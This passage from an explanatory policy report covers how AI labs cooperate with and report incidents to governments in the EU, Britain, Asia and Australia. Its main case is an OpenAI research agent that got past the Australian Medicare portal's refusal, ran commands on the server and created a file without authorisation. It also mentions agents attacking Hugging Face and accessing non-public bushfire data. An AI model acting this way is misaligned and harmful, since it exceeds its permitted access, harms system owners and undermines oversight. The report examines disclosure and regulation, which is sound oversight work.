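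Both labs told the Commission about those incidents before the public learned of them, an official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun, though perhaps the labs told it because they knew those powers soon would.

In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not clearly define how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI may not have broken the law. Still, officials can hold a company to a formal report much more easily than to an informal call, because the report has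 to describe what the company did to fix the problem and officials can later check whether that was true.

### Britain's agreements with the labs

Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has passed no such law. General laws on hacking and personal data still apply to the labs. For frontier safety, the government depends on cooperation, including legally non-binding memoranda of understanding that the science and technology department has signed with three companies.

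| Company | Signed | Main subjects besides safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Using Claude in public services; research on AI's economic effects |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Adoption in public services; investment in data centers |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Access to AI tools for British scientists; an automated research laboratory; education |

All three memoranda also provide for work with UK AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun that work.

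The labs gain commercially from these agreements even though a memorandum is not a contract. Their staff meet the officials who decide where a ministry could use AI, and can learn what a public service needs before it invites bids. Anthropic went on to build the pilot assistant for GOV.UK. A company can also mention its partnership with the British government when it approaches other governments or a cautious bank. A lab planning a data center benefits from the government's goodwill because it will need land and a connection to the electricity grid.

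Britain gets investment, early use of new tools and access for its testers. It might have got the access without the rest, because the testing began before the memoranda. But a lab has few reasons to keep cooperating with a government that offers it nothing and has no power over it.

### Can officials supervise a partner?

The British department that houses UK AISI, which looks for faults in AI companies' products, also wants those companies to invest and helps public bodies adopt their products. Suppose UK AISI finds a serious weakness in a model that a ministry has just begun to use. Publishing the finding could embarrass the minister and annoy the company, which could then give the testers less time with its next model. The institute has no legal power to demand that time, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the company. Its staff have reported serious faults to the labs, and having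 this incentive does not mean they hide anything. But outsiders cannot tell how often the institute softens or delays a finding, because the labs and the institute decide together what becomes public.

The EU has a milder version of the problem. The AI Office's lead scientific adviser works on innovation and adoption as well as testing, and the Office chairs a group in which the Code's signatories discuss how to apply it. The Office also wants labs to keep offering their models in Europe. But if its relationship with a lab breaks down, it can still demand documents, whereas UK AISI might lose its access.

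Britain could reduce the conflict without giving up its partnerships. It could give decisions about buying AI and attracting data centers to officials who have no say over testing, and let the institute publish its main findings on a fixed schedule without asking the company's permission. A short law guaranteeing the institute access to the most capable models would help more, because its testers would no longer depend on the labs' goodwill. The labs could hardly object in principle, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for compulsory testing in the United States.

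### What each system obtained

The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that, as of May 2026, UK AISI was the only European authority to have tested Claude Mythos Preview directly. Although the EU had an AI law, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model and could not say whether it would get access. OpenAI had by then offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

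Anthropic's caution was partly justified. A model that finds thousands of software flaws is valuable to thieves, and the Commission had not said how it would protect the model or which of several departments would use it. UK AISI had worked with Anthropic for years and could show how it handled such models. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen noted at the time that access would become mandatory in August where necessary, which may have helped the EU get the offer.

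UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 succeeded largely because engineers on both sides wanted to find the faults. The European Commission could order a company to open its model for testing, but it would still need skilled testers, and it would struggle to make the company's engineers help them.

The European Union's AI Office has used its legal powers to send formal questions to more than 30 companies that had stayed out of its informal talks. Britain has no way to make a lab that declines a memorandum explain how it contains its models. The law also meant the AI Office could ask OpenAI and Anthropic again when their first answers were too thin, although both companies do cooperate.

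## How do labs deal with governments in Asia and Australia?

A lab's regulatory presence can take the form of government approval in China, a legal agent in South Korea, and an office or partnership in Japan, India and Australia. Only China's system lets officials routinely keep unapproved models from the public. Australia offers the best test of looser ties, because OpenAI had staff there when one of its agents got into a government health portal in June 2026, yet the company did not tell the government for 84 days.

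### China requires approval before release

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers of services that could influence public opinion, which include most general chatbots, must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

The developer first assesses its own model, or hires someone to do it. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with information about the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials review the file and can try the model themselves before the national regulator decides. A company that builds an app on an approved model usually completes a simpler provincial registration.

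Technical requirements published in February 2024 covered 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and privacy violations. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

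This contact is mandatory for Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, so officials have far more power over a release than British testers do. But they use much of that power to control political content. The 2024 requirements listed biological weapons and self-replicating AI only as risks to watch and set no pass mark for either. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in the sense Western labs usually mean. The measures also exempt models that are not offered to the public, so an accident during an internal test could happen before any filing was due. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so they have no filing to make.

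### South Korea requires a local agent

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. A foreign AI company with no address or office in the country must appoint a domestic agent if it passes one of three thresholds: annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea. The agent submits safety documents to the government and helps the company carry out its duties. If the agent breaks the rules, the company is legally responsible.

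This resembles the EU's duty to appoint a representative, except that South Korea exempts smaller foreign companies. The maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, which is 0.003% of revenue for a company that just reaches the first threshold. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For now, large labs have more reason to comply to protect their reputation and their business in South Korea than to avoid a fine.

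A lab can also avoid needing an agent by opening an office, as OpenAI has done in Seoul. Neither such an office nor a representative in Europe has to employ safety researchers.

### Offices and agreements in Japan, India and Australia

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the act sets no fines. India's AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws. Labs have opened offices in both countries mostly because they want customers and engineers there. OpenAI chose Tokyo for its first Asian office in 2024, and Anthropic followed in 2025. In India, OpenAI chose New Delhi and Anthropic chose Bengaluru.

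Some of the labs' agreements with Japan and India concern AI adoption. OpenAI has worked with Japan's Digital Agency on AI tools for civil servants, and with India's national AI program on training people to use AI. Anthropic also has an arrangement with Japan's AI safety institute. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) compares this arrangement to Anthropic's work with the American and British institutes, which has led to fixes.

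Anthropic signed a memorandum with Australia on April 1, 2026. The company said work with the country's new AI Safety Institute was central to the agreement and promised to join in safety evaluations. The signed text, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), mentions "technical exchanges" with the institute but no evaluations. Much of the rest concerns economic research, energy, skills and the use of AI in public services. The memorandum has no legal effect and does not require Anthropic to report incidents.

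OpenAI's Australian program is more openly commercial. OpenAI says the program aims to develop infrastructure, workforce skills and the local AI industry. Godde reports in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer* that the company has also signed a memorandum with the state of South Australia.

Australia wants more from the labs than investment. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government believes officials would gain "access and influence" if the labs trained models in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told parliament that Australia would have to change its copyright laws to encourage training there. Like Britain, Australia may hesitate to confront companies whose investment it wants, although its response to the Medicare breach was fairly tough.

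### An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and its portal published statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

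There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The government dates the breach to June 18, while the documents date it to between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in San Francisco.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and likened the agent's actions to climbing a fence that was not very high, according to *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, an Associated Press report published by WSVN. Officials were worried because nobody had asked the agent to get around the barrier. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks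 Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had told the agent "no" and the agent had found a way around the refusal.

### Three months before the prime minister's office knew

It took 93 days for news of the breach to reach Albanese's office, and OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 to August 12 | 55 days | The breach went unnoticed for most or all of this time |
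| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI had a record of the breach but did not tell Australia |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal, had OpenAI's email, but Albanese's office did not know |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the incident by August 12, so OpenAI may have known slightly earlier. On September 10 the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first noticed the message almost 36 hours later.

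In *Report a cyber security system risk*, Services Australia tells people to use its reporting process for possible weaknesses and to report cyberattacks to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. OpenAI was reporting both a weakness and an intrusion by its own model. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on September 15, rated the incident's impact "low", informed the Directorate and took the portal offline. Albanese told the public about the incident on September 24.

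Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that it might never have been discovered without the company's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for looking through its old records and admitting what it found.

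Kwon had flown in to apologize. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He explained that OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he added that OpenAI's staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they looked for technical counterparts.

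OpenAI could have warned the agency privately, so the risk of causing panic was not a good reason to wait for more facts. While OpenAI waited, the portal stayed online with the same weakness. According to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that attackers now exploit a newly discovered flaw within about 10 hours, compared with two and a half years before AI. Even if he exaggerates, 29 days was far too long to wait.

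OpenAI reported the next breach much faster. According to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a digest from an Australian policy institute, OpenAI learned on September 29 that an agent had accessed non-public bushfire data held by the state of New South Wales, and it told the premier's office after a 48-hour review. Kwon credited new real-time monitoring for the quick warning. But the agent had accessed the data in June, so OpenAI must have found this breach by looking back too, and the case does not yet show faster detection.

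### Did OpenAI's presence in Australia help?

OpenAI's Australian connections do not seem to have sped up its first warning. The company had a local team, but its security staff emailed a public inbox, and the Signals Directorate did not contact the local team until September 16. Marles had met Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, HeadTopics reports. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. Either he missed an obvious chance to mention it, or OpenAI's security team had gone several weeks without telling him.

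The local team was more useful once the government knew what had happened. Its staff could give the Directorate some context, but officials still needed a technical briefing from OpenAI on September 22 to be confident they understood what the agent had done. A local office can help officials reach that point sooner if someone there has the authority to bring in the engineers.

Anthropic's memorandum has not been tested in the same way. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, told the October hearing that a search of "hundreds of millions of transcripts" had found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems. He said Anthropic would report any such case within days, but the memorandum would not require it to do so.

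The AI Safety Institute, which might seem the natural place to report a rogue agent, was still being established in May, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). In September, it learned of the breach only after a minister's adviser asked Services Australia whether anyone had contacted the institute. In an emergency, a named contact on each side who is available at all hours would help more than another statement of shared values, and labs and governments could agree on these contacts without a law.

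### Australia's planned law

In September the government ordered a rapid review of the incident. On November 10 it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and made its plans public, but it did not publish the findings or the full report. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

The blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes recommendations to consider mandatory, time-limited reports of AI safety incidents and to explore protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. The government is also considering requiring developers to maintain security controls during development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation.

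A new regulator would enforce the rules and could impose large penalties, while the AI Safety Institute would run the evaluations. Ministers expect to give more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the standards in parliament in 2027. Until then, Australia will have to rely mainly on the labs' cooperation and its general laws.

The review also recommends that officials consider a crime of "failure to prevent" harm by an AI model. It would apply to a developer that did not take reasonable steps to stop the harm. Prosecution is otherwise difficult because criminal law usually requires that a person intended the act, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one. But a court would have to decide which steps are reasonable when even the best labs do not fully understand their models.

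OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. HeadTopics writes that the agent broke no current law, but the police statement does not establish that, and Albanese avoided the question when a reporter asked.

### What a duty to report would have changed

Australia already requires some operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes. Such rules apply to the organization under attack, which cannot report a breach it has not noticed. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI knew about the incident, so a useful law would have to require the developer to report.

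The benefit would depend on the deadline. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of documenting the breach on August 12, Australia would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. With the 15 days California normally allows, it would have heard by August 27, 14 days earlier than it did. Neither deadline would have shortened the 55 days before the breach appeared in OpenAI's records, or the nine days the news took to reach Albanese's office. Australia has promised clearer rules for its own agencies to address the second delay.

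A deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach could also reward a company for not looking for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, at considerable expense. A less careful lab would have missed the breach and so had nothing to report. Australia could prevent this by requiring labs to monitor their agents and keep records that an inspector can search. Protecting labs that report promptly would also help, as long as it did not excuse a lab that had ignored obvious dangers.

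Lawmakers must also decide which incidents labs have to report. If the law had covered only serious harm, OpenAI could have argued that the Medicare breach was exempt, since Services Australia rated the impact as low and Albanese later called the direct implications minor. A duty to report any unauthorized access to someone else's system would be clearer. It would produce some trivial reports, but officials could sort through those more easily than they could discover an unreported breach.

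OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting. This would require little change from them, because OpenAI says it now notifies people even when it has only partial information, and Anthropic says it would notify them within days. Their response to the "failure to prevent" offense will be more informative, because that offense could make them answer in court for how they train and test their models.
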